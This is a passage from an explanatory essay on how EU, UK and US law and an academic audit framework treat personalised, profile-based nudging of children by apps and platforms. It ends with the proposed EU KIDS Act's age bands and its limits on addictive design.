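The GDPR also says, in recital 71, that a decision made by software alone "should not concern a child" if it affects someone's legal position or has a similarly significant effect, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Recitals form the preamble, which guides how courts and regulators read the law but is not binding. The binding articles on such decisions do not mention children. In an older version of the ICO's guidance *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions*, the regulator therefore concluded that these decisions should not be the norm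 for children, but that the law did not ban them outright.

A nudge falls within this passage only if its effect is serious enough. The ICO thought that profiling might qualify if it led a child to make poor food choices that harmed their health. A single alert about football hardly could, but personalised nudging consists of hundreds of such trivial decisions. None would qualify on its own, even if together they made a boy lose an hour of sleep a night.

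### Parental consent in American law

American federal law requires a parent's agreement more often, but for fewer children. In 1998, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which created the duty to notify the parents of under-13s and get their consent. The rule that implements it also covers services aimed at under-13s, whether or not they know a user's age, and requires the consent to be "verifiable". Parents can ask what types of data the service holds, have the data deleted and stop further collection. The service can't demand more data from a child than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity. These protections end at 13, so COPPA doesn't cover either of the two 14-year-olds with Instagram.

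The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the rule for the first time since 2013, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. According to the FTC's announcement, the main change is that companies must get separate parental consent to disclose children's data to third parties, including for targeted advertising. Previously, one consent could cover both the service's own use of the data and its disclosure to others. Now a parent can let a game store a child's progress but refuse to let it pass the data to advertisers. The notice to parents must identify the recipients, or the specific categories they fall into, and state the purpose of the disclosure, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the COPPA Rule*.

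Disclosures that are "integral" to the service are exempt from the second consent. For other disclosures, the FTC left companies to decide how and when to ask for it. Venable's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule Changes* (2025) quotes the agency's hope that they will do so in a way that helps parents make "deliberate and meaningful choices". A company could meet the requirement with a clear question on its own screen, or with a second box just below the first, which a hurried parent may tick out of habit.

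The FTC came close to regulating nudges directly. COPPA lets services collect persistent identifiers, such as a device's ID number, without parental consent if they need them to run the service. In 2024, the FTC proposed that companies relying on this exception should not use the identifiers to contact a child in ways that "encourage or prompt use" of the service. An app would have needed parental consent before sending a nine-year-old an alert to bring her back. Consumer groups supported the proposal because such techniques exploit children's developmental weaknesses, and one supporter wanted parents to decide whether to allow them. Most commenters opposed it, and some said the wording was so broad that it might cover any improvement to an app, or a single notification a day.

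The FTC dropped the proposal in 2025, saying it would also have stopped helpful prompts. The agency said it shared the concern about techniques that maximise children's engagement and might act against them using its general powers over unfair or deceptive practices. Its reasoning is odd because the proposal would still have let services send homework reminders with a parent's consent. If parents can tell useful prompts from harmful ones, the fact that some prompts are helpful is a reason to ask for their consent.

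A group of state attorneys general had suggested another distinction, between personalisation driven by the user, such as a child rearranging an app's layout, and personalisation driven by the operator, such as an app picking videos based on what the child has watched. Only the first would have counted as part of running the service. The FTC declined to adopt this distinction too, after objections that it was unclear and ignored the benefits of personalisation in education.

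COPPA also does not cover inferences from data collected from sources other than the child, because the FTC concluded that these are not personal information under the Act. If a company buys data about a neighbourhood and guesses that a child's family is wealthy, COPPA gives the parents no right to know about the guess.

### An explained feed and an unprofiled one

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives users of any age some control over recommender systems. Under Article 27, platforms must set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of each system and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes this transparency as one way the DSA tries to empower users.

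The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms must explain the relative importance of the parameters but need not list every one or give their weights. A mother who reads the terms might therefore learn that viewing time matters more than location, but she would not learn how much more, or why her son got a particular clip.

Article 38 gives families a more practical option. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. A teenager can, for example, see posts in chronological order or videos that are popular in their country. This answers the complaint that people can escape a personalised feed only by leaving the service. But Article 38 does not make the unprofiled version the default, so someone in the family has to know about it and turn it on. The DSA bans adverts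 that rely on profiling minors, so families do not have a choice about those.

### The UK Children's Code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, is the most detailed set of rules on informed choice. Since September 2021, companies have had to follow it for online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those meant mainly for adults. The ICO's *Default settings* starts from the premise that many children accept whatever settings they get. A choice that children have to look for will therefore protect few of them, so the Code requires high privacy by default.

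Suppose a video app wants to use the boy's viewing history to choose clips, his active hours to time alerts, and both to select adverts. Under the ICO's *Profiling*, the Code's standard on the subject, the app should give him three separate switches, all off by default. One switch for "a personalised service" would be too vague. When he turns on the first, the app must explain what will happen to his data and what the risks are, in words suited to his age. It must also encourage him to ask an adult, and to leave the switch off if he is unsure. The ICO's *Transparency* calls for "bite-sized" explanations at this point, as well as the full privacy policy.

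When a child changes a privacy setting, the app should generally let them keep the change or return to high privacy at the end of the session. A software update must not undo the child's choices, and siblings who share a tablet should have their own settings wherever possible.

There are two exceptions to the rules on switches. First, a service needs no switch for profiling that is so essential to what the child has asked for that there would be no service without it. The ICO reads this narrowly. Advertising that pays for a service does not qualify, except perhaps on a site whose purpose is to offer vouchers. A social network would also struggle to call profiling essential if it already runs an unprofiled feed for users in the EU. Second, a company may leave a switch on if it has a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. For instance, it might need to remember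 that a disabled child uses subtitles. A news publisher with editorial control over its articles may also have a good argument, because children have a right to information.

The ICO's *Parental controls* requires an obvious sign to the child when a parent is monitoring them. This gives the child some protection from secret supervision, but the Code does not settle how much a parent should see.

A separate standard, the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, forbids designs that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. Its examples include a large green "yes" beside a small "no", and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the private one takes six. A service may not preselect an older age for a child either. Nudges towards privacy and wellbeing are welcome, and the ICO considers the use of personal data for wellbeing nudges likely to be fair if the company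 meets its other legal duties. The recommendations change with age:

| Age | How to present a change to the privacy settings | Role of parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | As a rule, without explanation; nudge the child to keep high privacy | Nudge the child towards a parent; consider alerting the parent or blocking the change without one |
| 6–9 | As a rule, with a simple explanation; nudge the child to keep high privacy | As for 0–5 |
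| 10–12 | Explain the feature and its risks; encourage a conscious decision | Suggest asking a parent; consider alerting the parent or blocking the change without one |
| 13–15 | As for 10–12 | Mention parents as one source of support; consider further steps if the risks call for them |
| 16–17 | As for 10–12 | Mention parents as one source of support |

At every age the settings start at high privacy. Even the wording about breaks changes with age: services should "nudge" children under 13 to take them but only "suggest" them to teenagers. This approach applies the principle of evolving capacities to service design, and it addresses Faisal's complaint about the single cut-off better than Article 8 does. But it also implies that informed choice is not the right model for a six-year-old, whom the service should steer towards the safer option.

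### The Code since the 2025 Act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and its main changes to the rules on children's data and automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act left the Code in force. The Code creates no duties of its own, but the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes it as the ICO's main means of judging whether a company has complied with the UK GDPR. The Act gave the Code firmer support by adding a duty to the UK GDPR itself. Services that children are likely to use must now take account of how best to protect and support them, and of their different needs at different ages. A company that already follows the Code is likely to meet this duty, according to the ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?*.

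The Act loosened the rules on automated decisions, however. Previously, a company could let software alone make a significant decision about someone only if the person explicitly consented, the decision was needed for a contract or the law authorised it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The company must now tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and provide human review if they ask. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. For other data, a family no longer has to agree in advance but can challenge the decision afterwards.

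The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, warns in *New UK data law* that such changes risk undermining the Code's safeguards. The ICO has not relaxed its guidance so far. Its current advice, revised in May 2026, is that companies should avoid profiling children "wherever possible". It repeats that profiling should be off by default and adds that commercial marketing is unlikely to be a good enough reason to turn it on. But the ICO says in *The Children's Code* that its guidance is under review because of the Act, so the details may change.

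The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) estimates that changes by several platforms between April 2024 and October 2025 affected over three million child users. The trade site DIGIT reported that a later update, in 2026, put the estimate at close to five million. Neither estimate measures how many of these children made an informed choice or were better off.

### Where the Code overrides consent

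The Code provides for switches and explanations, but it does not treat a family's agreement as sufficient. A company may profile children only if it has suitable measures to protect them from harmful effects, such as a feed that leads a girl from recipes to extreme dieting. If it can't provide such measures, it must not use profiles to recommend content to children and must prevent them from turning this profiling on. The company would then have to refuse a 16-year-old a personalised feed even if she and her mother both understood the risks and wanted it.

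When a company recommends a video based on a child's history, it uses the child's data to choose what the child sees. The ICO therefore holds the company more responsible for that video, even if another user made it, than for one the child searches for. Where the evidence of harm is inconclusive, companies should err on the side of caution.

The Code covers some of the nudges that the FTC decided not to restrict. Its list of things that may harm children's health or wellbeing includes "strategies used to extend user engagement, such as timed notifications that respond to inactivity". An alert sent because a girl hasn't opened the app for three days closely fits this description. The alert is not automatically illegal, but the company cannot justify it just by showing that she turned notifications on.

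Before it profiles any child, the company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. The company does the assessment itself and must consult the ICO only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

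## The case for allowing nudges that pass an audit

A company that assesses the risks of its own nudges has an incentive to underestimate them. On this view, an independent, competent auditor should check what a nudge is for, how it works and what could go wrong. If the nudge passes, the company may use it on children, even if it relies on a profile.

### Nudges that help

The software that sent "Quiet evening?" to lonely teenagers would work just as well with a different objective. A video app could learn when a 13-year-old is most willing to put his phone down, and suggest stopping then. A chatbot could suggest talking to the school nurse to a girl who keeps mentioning skipped meals. A ban on personalised nudging would remove these prompts along with the harmful ones.

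The philosopher Marianna Ganapini and the AI ethicist Enrico Panai wrote *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Ganapini argues that no technology is good or bad in isolation. She treats nudging as one risk factor among several, and argues that small risks can combine into a large one. For example, a prompt to add new friends may be harmless in a game that only one school class can join, but dangerous on a network where any adult can message a child.

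The ICO welcomes nudges towards privacy and wellbeing. Under its audit guidance, it looks for features such as pause and save buttons, and counts the absence of positive nudges as a risk because children may not keep high privacy settings without support.

But most of these helpful nudges don't need a profile. A pause button is the same for everyone, and a reminder at nine on school nights depends only on the day and time. The argument therefore supports a personalised nudge only if tailoring improves on the plain version enough to justify collecting the data. Lee and colleagues used simulations to show how easily a company can credit personalisation with a gain that came from dropping weak messages.

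### How Ganapini and Panai's audit works

Ganapini and Panai wrote their framework for social media and video games. They want nudging systems for children to keep "a level of moral inertia and neutrality", which roughly means that the nudges should not push a child's situation towards harm. Anything likely to do so counts as an ethical risk, which the company should remove or reduce. The company should also reinforce any unplanned benefits. Ganapini and Panai don't commit to one ethical theory, so that people with different values and laws can use the audit.

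Many AI audits follow a product through its life, from design to use. Ganapini and Panai's audit instead starts from a "moral situation", an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which an agent affects a receiver by passing on information. Here the agent is the software, the receiver is the child and the information includes the nudge. The auditor works through more than 90 questions about these three elements and how the company oversees them. Each question is paired with a type of evidence, such as a published policy, an internal manual, the code or a test of the product.

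The questions grow out of a risk analysis. On social media, Ganapini and Panai identify five factors that nudging can make worse:

- The software is complex and keeps changing, so its effects are hard to foresee.
- The network is open, and the company can't control everything that people post or send.
- Harm is slow to detect. Each child sees something different, and the company needs a lot of data before one child's experience stands out as abnormal.
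- Children may misunderstand what they see.
- They may also find it hard to resist.

Suggested remedies include breaks, stricter limits on who can follow a minor, support from developmental psychologists, and telling children and parents in real time that a nudge is in use.

For games, Ganapini and Panai concentrate on dark patterns. Some push players to spend more time or money than they otherwise would, and others use friendships, for instance by giving a bonus to players who persuade friends to subscribe. They recommend pause functions, spending limits and healthy defaults. They also advise companies to avoid automated profiling of children, and to carry out a data protection impact assessment if they do profile them. But they don't assign weights or probabilities to these factors, so two auditors could agree on every fact about a game and still disagree about whether its risk is acceptable.

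### One bedtime notification

In an invented case, a video app has learned that a 13-year-old boy tends to stop watching after a football clip. At 9.40 on a school night, just after such a clip, it sends him a notification: "Good place to stop? You've got school tomorrow." The table applies six of the framework's questions to this case.

| Question | What the auditor could examine | Is there an objective answer? |
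|---|---|---|
| Does the software create a separate sequence of nudges for each child? | Code and logs | Yes |
| Is profiling off by default, unless the company has justified it? | The settings on a new account; the company's reasons | For the setting, yes; for the reasons, no |
| Does the wording suit the child's age? | A readability score; a psychologist's opinion | In part: a formula can't tell whether the message makes him feel guilty |
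| Does the screen show that a nudge is in progress? | The app itself | Yes |
| Do experts keep checking a sample of the messages? | Records of who checked what, and when | For the sampling, yes; for the experts' judgement, no |
| Is the nudge in the child's best interests? | His sleep, his mood and what he wants | No |

The questions with objective answers are mostly about whether something exists. An auditor can establish that the app sends each child a different sequence, but this doesn't make the sequence good or bad. The last question matters most and is the hardest to score. Ganapini and Panai describe their work as the groundwork for an audit, offer no method for rating companies, and acknowledge that the work had not yet been proven in practice.

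Some of the questions also create difficulties. A sign that a nudge is in progress would be useful beside a single notification, but in a feed ordered entirely by software, the sign would always be on. Another question in the framework is whether the company has checked, at registration, if a child belongs to a protected group and how well the child understands language. The app could then word its message for a boy with dyslexia, but only if it knew about his dyslexia, and under another question the company should leave profiling off. Ganapini and Panai call such checks "particularly sensitive" and want the company's ethics committee to oversee them.

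### Assessments and audits in European law

The closest legal equivalent of a check on a single nudge is the data protection impact assessment that a company must carry out before it profiles a child. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the company must explain what the data is for and judge whether using it is necessary and proportionate. The ICO wants companies to consider the risks of any nudge technique in these assessments. It also warns against countdown offers that rush children into buying, and suggests assessing the risks of sending large volumes of push notifications. The company behind the bedtime message would have to explain why it needs a boy's viewing history when the time of day might be enough. But it doesn't have to publish its answer, so his parents may never see it.

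The DSA requires more of the largest platforms. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include any actual or foreseeable negative effects on children's rights and the protection of minors. Under Article 35, the platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Under Article 37, they must hire an independent auditor to check, at least once a year, whether they comply with the DSA. They must publish the assessments and the audit reports.

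These duties do not apply to smaller platforms, but Article 28 requires all online platforms open to minors, except those run by the smallest firms, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) explains that the guidelines introduce a "risk review", in which a platform works out whether its overall risk to minors is low, medium or high. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it enforces Article 28.

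A platform that fails its audit can keep running the same feed while it responds to the auditor's recommendations. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, according to the *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which carries out such audits itself. This figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because one failed obligation can make the overall opinion negative, and only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative.

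### What the auditors reported about minors

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from 2024. It looked at the ban on adverts based on profiling minors, which applies when a platform is "reasonably certain" that a user is under 18. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors treated users' stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 would have counted as an adult. Meta showed no adverts to users it identified as minors. TikTok's auditors gave no opinion on its general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it.

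KPMG found that in the second round, 52% of the opinions on that general duty were positive and another 24% were positive with comments. The rest were negative or reached no conclusion. Auditors mostly urged better age checks on adult sites and marketplaces, and could not reach a view on several social media platforms because of Commission investigations. Article 25, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, is more closely related to nudging. Under that article, auditors gave one platform a negative opinion for its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

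The third round of Digital Services Act risk reports was coming out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now measure themselves against the Commission's guidelines, which Meta describes as "fully integrated" into its work. Auditors can still disagree with their clients. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites, and its auditor again rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. But Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

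Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a remedy. A company could therefore pass with thorough paperwork even if its feed kept children up at night. Solarova and colleagues add that a one-time inspection can miss what a learning system does later.

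Albert also describes a stricter auditor, FTI Consulting, which gave X, formerly Twitter, negative opinions on its risk management in the first round, although the Commission was already investigating. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk management and replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Most large audit firms follow the same policy, reasoning that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Parents therefore learn least from audits of the platforms that most concern the regulator.

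### Whose goals, and whose interests?

An audit can be neutral between many goals. A chess app and a prayer app could both remind children to practise, and an auditor needn't decide which activity is more worthwhile. But the auditor needs a standard of harm. In her summary of *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill to define harm as the violation of key interests and rights. People of many outlooks could accept this as a minimum standard, but it is still a moral one. The question about best interests requires more than a standard of harm, since a nudge may do a child neither harm nor good.

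Engagement is the hard case because getting a 13-year-old to spend more time on a product is neither plainly harmful nor obviously good for him. Ganapini and Panai ask whether the company has a procedure for balancing children's interests against those of shareholders, and whether it records and justifies its decisions. They want the auditor to judge the quality of that justification "not ethically but procedurally". A company could therefore pass this question by recording that its ethics committee weighed half an hour of a child's sleep against advertising revenue and chose the revenue. The nudge ought to fail the question on best interests, but the framework has no rule for which answer should prevail when the two conflict.

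It is also unclear who decides what a child's interests are. Ganapini and Panai refer to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers health and safety but also privacy and the freedom to form one's own views. They want parents, teachers and young people to sit on the ethics committee alongside experts, partly to avoid paternalism. This would bring out disagreements but might not settle them. The boy might want to stay up for a match that all his friends are watching, while his mother wants him asleep by ten. A psychologist could tell the committee how much sleep he needs, but the committee would still have to weigh that against a night with his friends.

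Companies largely make these judgements themselves under the DSA, though its preamble calls on them to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, where appropriate. The children's rights network Eurochild complains in *Online platforms risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* that the assessments don't reflect children's experience online and give no data on whether safeguards work. Platforms wrote some of the benchmarks for the first audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Regulators have been slow to offer benchmarks of their own. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) lists measures such as turning off autoplay and infinite scroll for minors by default, but declines to call any of them good practice.

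### Effects nobody intended

Even a nudge with a good purpose can backfire. Suppose the app now sends its bedtime message at 9.40 to 1,000 children, of whom 300 are watching and 700 have put their phones away. The message persuades 60 of the 300 to stop, but the buzz leads 70 of the 700 to pick up their phones and start watching. The company can truthfully report that a fifth of the children who were watching stopped, although ten more children are watching than before. An auditor who read only the wording and the stated purpose would probably approve the message.

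Ganapini and Panai anticipate this kind of problem. They ask whether the company has looked for unintended nudges, whether it monitors unusual behaviour among children, and whether an independent centre follows the effects over the medium to long term. An auditor who took these questions seriously might identify the 70 children. The framework leaves the choice of method open, but the most direct would be to withhold the message from some children at random, as Meta did with its notifications.

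Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, so platforms' assessments aren't limited to the effects they intended. Albert gives an example from X, which had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X assessed the policy only as a safeguard, and its auditor, FTI, objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk. A bedtime notification can likewise be both a safeguard and a source of risk, and an audit that assesses it only as a safeguard will miss the risk.

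In November 2026, the European Commission raised this kind of objection itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) explains that TikTok allegedly failed to adequately assess and reduce the risk of people, particularly young users, being drawn into content that harms their wellbeing. This could happen without anyone at TikTok intending a sad teenager to see one sad video after another. If the finding stands, TikTok will have broken the law partly by failing to assess that risk properly.

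## The case for switching off or banning profile-based nudges

On the strictest of the three views, a service should not use a child's profile to steer the child at all, so that protection doesn't depend on an audit finding the damage later. Teenagers had been scrolling TikTok's feed for years before the Commission objected to how the company had assessed its risks. A rule can switch personalised nudges off by default, letting a teenager or parent turn them back on, or ban them entirely. European lawmakers use both methods, and journalists tend to call either one a ban in headlines.

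### The argument from autonomy

Smith and de Villiers-Botha make the philosophical case in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A decision is autonomous only if the values and desires behind it also developed without manipulation or coercion.
2. Children are still forming their values and desires, so interference now can affect decisions they make decades later.
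3. Hypernudging works more accurately on children than on adults, and children are less able to notice it or get away from it.
4. Interfering with someone's autonomy is legitimate only if there is a good reason for it and the party doing it has a mandate and is accountable. Commercial hypernudges of children usually fail on both counts.
5. Lawmakers should therefore prohibit most hypernudging of children.

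The first step rests on a historical account of autonomy. Smith and de Villiers-Botha imagine a woman who has lived in an isolated cult since infancy. If she has never encountered another way of life, her decision to stay is hardly her own, even if nobody pressures her when she makes it. They distinguish the "exploration phase", in which people acquire their values and tastes, from the "application phase", in which they make particular decisions. An alert that gets a girl to open an app affects one decision, while a feed that spends five years showing her the same idea of how women should look may affect what she wants.

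Children are vulnerable in this phase for two reasons, which the paper takes from the philosopher Johannes Giesinger. Harm can affect their development as well as their present state, as when hunger stunts a child's growth. They are also worse at avoiding harm, because they may not recognise a dangerous situation or know how to leave it.

Smith and de Villiers-Botha argue that hypernudges affect children more than adults, partly because companies can target children more accurately. Children tend to disclose more about themselves, so a company can build a more detailed profile. Hello Barbie, a talking doll that went on sale in 2015 and has since been discontinued, had a game in which the child chose a shop in an imaginary town for each member of the family. If the child put Dad in the pet shop, the doll asked which animals he liked best. It used such answers to shape later conversations,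 with the aim of getting the child to share more and to want more Barbie products. Children are also more impulsive than adults, and their moods change more often, so there are more moments when a well-timed prompt could influence them. Smith and de Villiers-Botha infer the greater effect from these traits and do not cite an experiment that compares the same hypernudge on children and adults.

Even a powerful influence can be legitimate. The state may lock up a murderer to protect other people, and a doctor may stop a mentally ill patient from harming herself. Parents overrule their children for the child's sake, and society has given them that job and can hold them to account. A company that times alerts to sell advertising has no such job, and it does not send the alerts for the child's sake.

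### From "can undermine" to "prohibit"

The argument moves from what hypernudging could do to what the law should forbid. Many things can shape a child's values, including an older cousin, a football club, a religious school and a favourite series of novels, and few people would ban them for that reason. Smith and de Villiers-Botha deal with this by counting only manipulation and coercion as undue influence. They then have to show that hypernudges are manipulative. They call hypernudging deceptive in general because it tries to bypass people's reasoning or restrict their choices, which comes close to assuming what they need to show. Some hypernudges, such as an alert about a football clip, may do neither.

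Smith and de Villiers-Botha's evidence of lasting harm is thin. Their most alarming example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica reportedly used music, dances and videos to make voting unpopular among the young. The firm expected one party's supporters to vote anyway. Smith and de Villiers-Botha repeat the claim that the campaign tipped the election but concede that its effect may be hard to determine. The campaign also targeted an age group rather than individuals, so it hardly counts as a hypernudge.

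The fourth step supports the conclusion better because it does not depend on proof of harm. If a stranger reads a girl's diary to work out what to sell her, he wrongs her even if she buys nothing. On this reading, the company has to show that its nudge benefits the child, and most companies could not. But the same argument would apply to a toy shop that puts its dolls at a six-year-old's eye level, since the shop has no mandate from society either. A personalised nudge differs because it draws on a record of the child and keeps adjusting, but how much this matters depends on how much stronger it makes the influence.

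Caution is another reason to restrict profile-based nudges. A woman whose tastes came partly from a feed she used as a child will still feel that they are her own, so she is unlikely to complain. Researchers can compare groups of children who had different feeds, but this would take years and could not show who she would otherwise have become. Lawmakers who wait for that kind of proof might never get it, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence where children would lose little. The argument is therefore stronger for banning adverts based on browsing history, which few 14-year-olds would miss, than for banning personalised feeds, which many would.

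Smith and de Villiers-Botha's own ideal, that people should be free to explore a wide variety of desires and values, is also a reason against a total ban. A girl in a small town who watches every astronomy video to the end may discover more from a personalised feed than from a list of what is popular in her country. But the personalised feed may instead show her only make-up videos. Both kinds of feed influence her values, so a ban replaces one influence with another.

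### The exception for a child in trouble

Smith and de Villiers-Botha make an exception for a nudge that helps a depressed child only if it comes from someone responsible for the child's welfare and the benefit outweighs the harm to the child's autonomy. If a video app detects signs of depression in what a 15-year-old watches, they hold that the company should not nudge him to seek help, because nobody has made it responsible for his welfare and nobody can properly hold it to account. They leave open whether the law should require the company to pass on what it knows to an appropriate authority.

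This would force the company with the warning signs either to keep quiet or to report the boy, even though a message that only he sees might intrude on him much less than a report to an authority. A public health service could design the prompt and let the app deliver it. That would put an accountable body in charge, but the service would depend on a profile that a company built for commercial reasons.

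Consent does not justify commercial hypernudges either. Smith and de Villiers-Botha grant, for the sake of argument, that adults can consent to being deceived, but they argue that parents cannot consent to it for a child, because parental consent does not make the nudge good for the child. They want the law to limit what parents can consent to. They also object that privacy law deals mainly with whether a company obtained data properly, and say it should also cover how the company's use of the data affects the child. They favour a "clean data slate", a proposed ban on storing data about children up to a certain age, though they accept that some children benefit from having their data stored. Without stored data, a service could not build a profile on which to base its nudges.

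### What European law already forbids

The ban on profiled advertising in Article 28 of the DSA comes closest to this position, because it applies regardless of consent. It protects users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) puts it, but it covers only adverts. Under this provision, a platform that knows the boy's age may still use his football clips to pick the next clip he sees, though not to pick an advert for boots.

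The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on Article 28 go much further, though they are not binding. Like the UK's Children's Code, they rely heavily on default settings. Under the guidelines, push notifications should be off by default for minors, and always off during normal sleeping hours for the child's age. Autoplay, streaks, "like" counts and typing indicators should also be off by default.

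Under these guidelines, the girl on the bus could turn notifications on and still hear about a close friend's story, because the friend is a direct contact. But Instagram should not time the alert artificially to win back her attention. The boy should not get an alert about a clip from an account he has never followed, even if he has notifications on. The guidelines also ask platforms to consider removing some features from minors' accounts or making some defaults impossible to change, which would ban those features instead of letting minors switch them on.

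For recommender systems, the guidelines distinguish explicit signals, such as choosing a topic, answering a survey or pressing "not interested", from implicit signals, such as clicking, scrolling and lingering on a video. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms must prioritise explicit signals and may rely on implicit ones only when this is in the child's best interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, notes that no regulatory framework had made this distinction before. The distinction matters for personalised nudging because several of the companies in the FTC's report said that past activity was often the most important input to their models.

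The guidelines forbid AI chatbots on these platforms from nudging minors towards purchases, but they don't oppose nudging as such. They recommend tools that discourage long sessions, and these tools may include nudges towards safer options.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a binding ban with a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

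Because an effect is enough, even without intent, the company behind the invented app that sent "Quiet evening?" to lonely teenagers could not defend itself by saying that nobody had planned to exploit them. But a regulator would have to show that the alerts materially changed the teenagers' behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm. One more evening on an app would not meet that test. The Act's preamble includes harms that build up over time, so months of lost sleep might, if someone could trace them to the alerts. The binding rule therefore doesn't cover most everyday nudges, and the more detailed rules that do are not legally binding.

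### Pressure for stricter rules

On 26 November 2025, the European Parliament called for binding rules in a resolution that passed by 483 votes to 92. Parliament wanted to ban engagement-based recommender systems for minors and require services to turn off features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and reward loops by default. It also proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution puts pressure on the Commission, which drafts EU laws, but creates no duties for companies.

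In July 2026, an expert panel advised the Commission on children's safety online, and the EU demanded a "youth mode" for social media. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists highly personalised recommender systems among the features at issue, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

Some politicians want their countries to act on their own. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) describes a proposed Dutch law that would cover all digital platforms. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents a single European age limit partly as a way to avoid diverging national rules.

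### The KIDS Act and the age of the user

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It is not law. As the lawyer Etienne Wery stresses in Wery (2026), in *KIDS Act*, the Parliament and the member states' governments still have to examine and adopt it, and may change it. The proposal would sort young people by age on social networks and video-sharing platforms with certain risky features:

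| Age | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; from age 3, a parent may let a child use a video service made for under-13s through the parent's account | Personalisation and recommendations off; one hour a day |
| 13–14 | A limited account that a parent sets up and supervises | One hour a day, which parents can shorten but not extend; parents can approve contacts |
| 15–17 | Their own account, without a parent's permission under the Act | No daily limit; protective design rules still apply |

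*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) lists five features, any one of which would trigger the age limits: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from beyond a user's existing connections, and designs that encourage uninterrupted use or prompt people to return. Profiling would therefore be a reason to keep a 12-year-old off a service, and a company could in principle avoid the age limits by dropping all five features.

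Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that, in practice, every platform with a large audience has at least one of them. He also identifies several limits to the proposal. It restricts accounts, so a child could still watch YouTube videos without one, and it leaves out messaging services. A 15-year-old in Germany could open an account without asking her parents but would still need their consent to the processing of her data, because the Act does not change the GDPR.

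These age bands reflect children's growing abilities better than a uniform ban up to 18 would. For 13- and 14-year-olds, however, the proposal relies on a parent's permission, which Smith and de Villiers-Botha do not accept as a justification on its own. The parent has much less to decide than under the first view, because the Act fixes the maximum time and many of the settings.

### Addictive features and recommendations

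The protective design rules would apply up to age 18. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) gives examples from the text, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back to a service, and streaks that penalise users for staying away. The wording about notifications would cover a model that identifies teenagers who have cut down on an app and sends them the alert most likely to bring them back.

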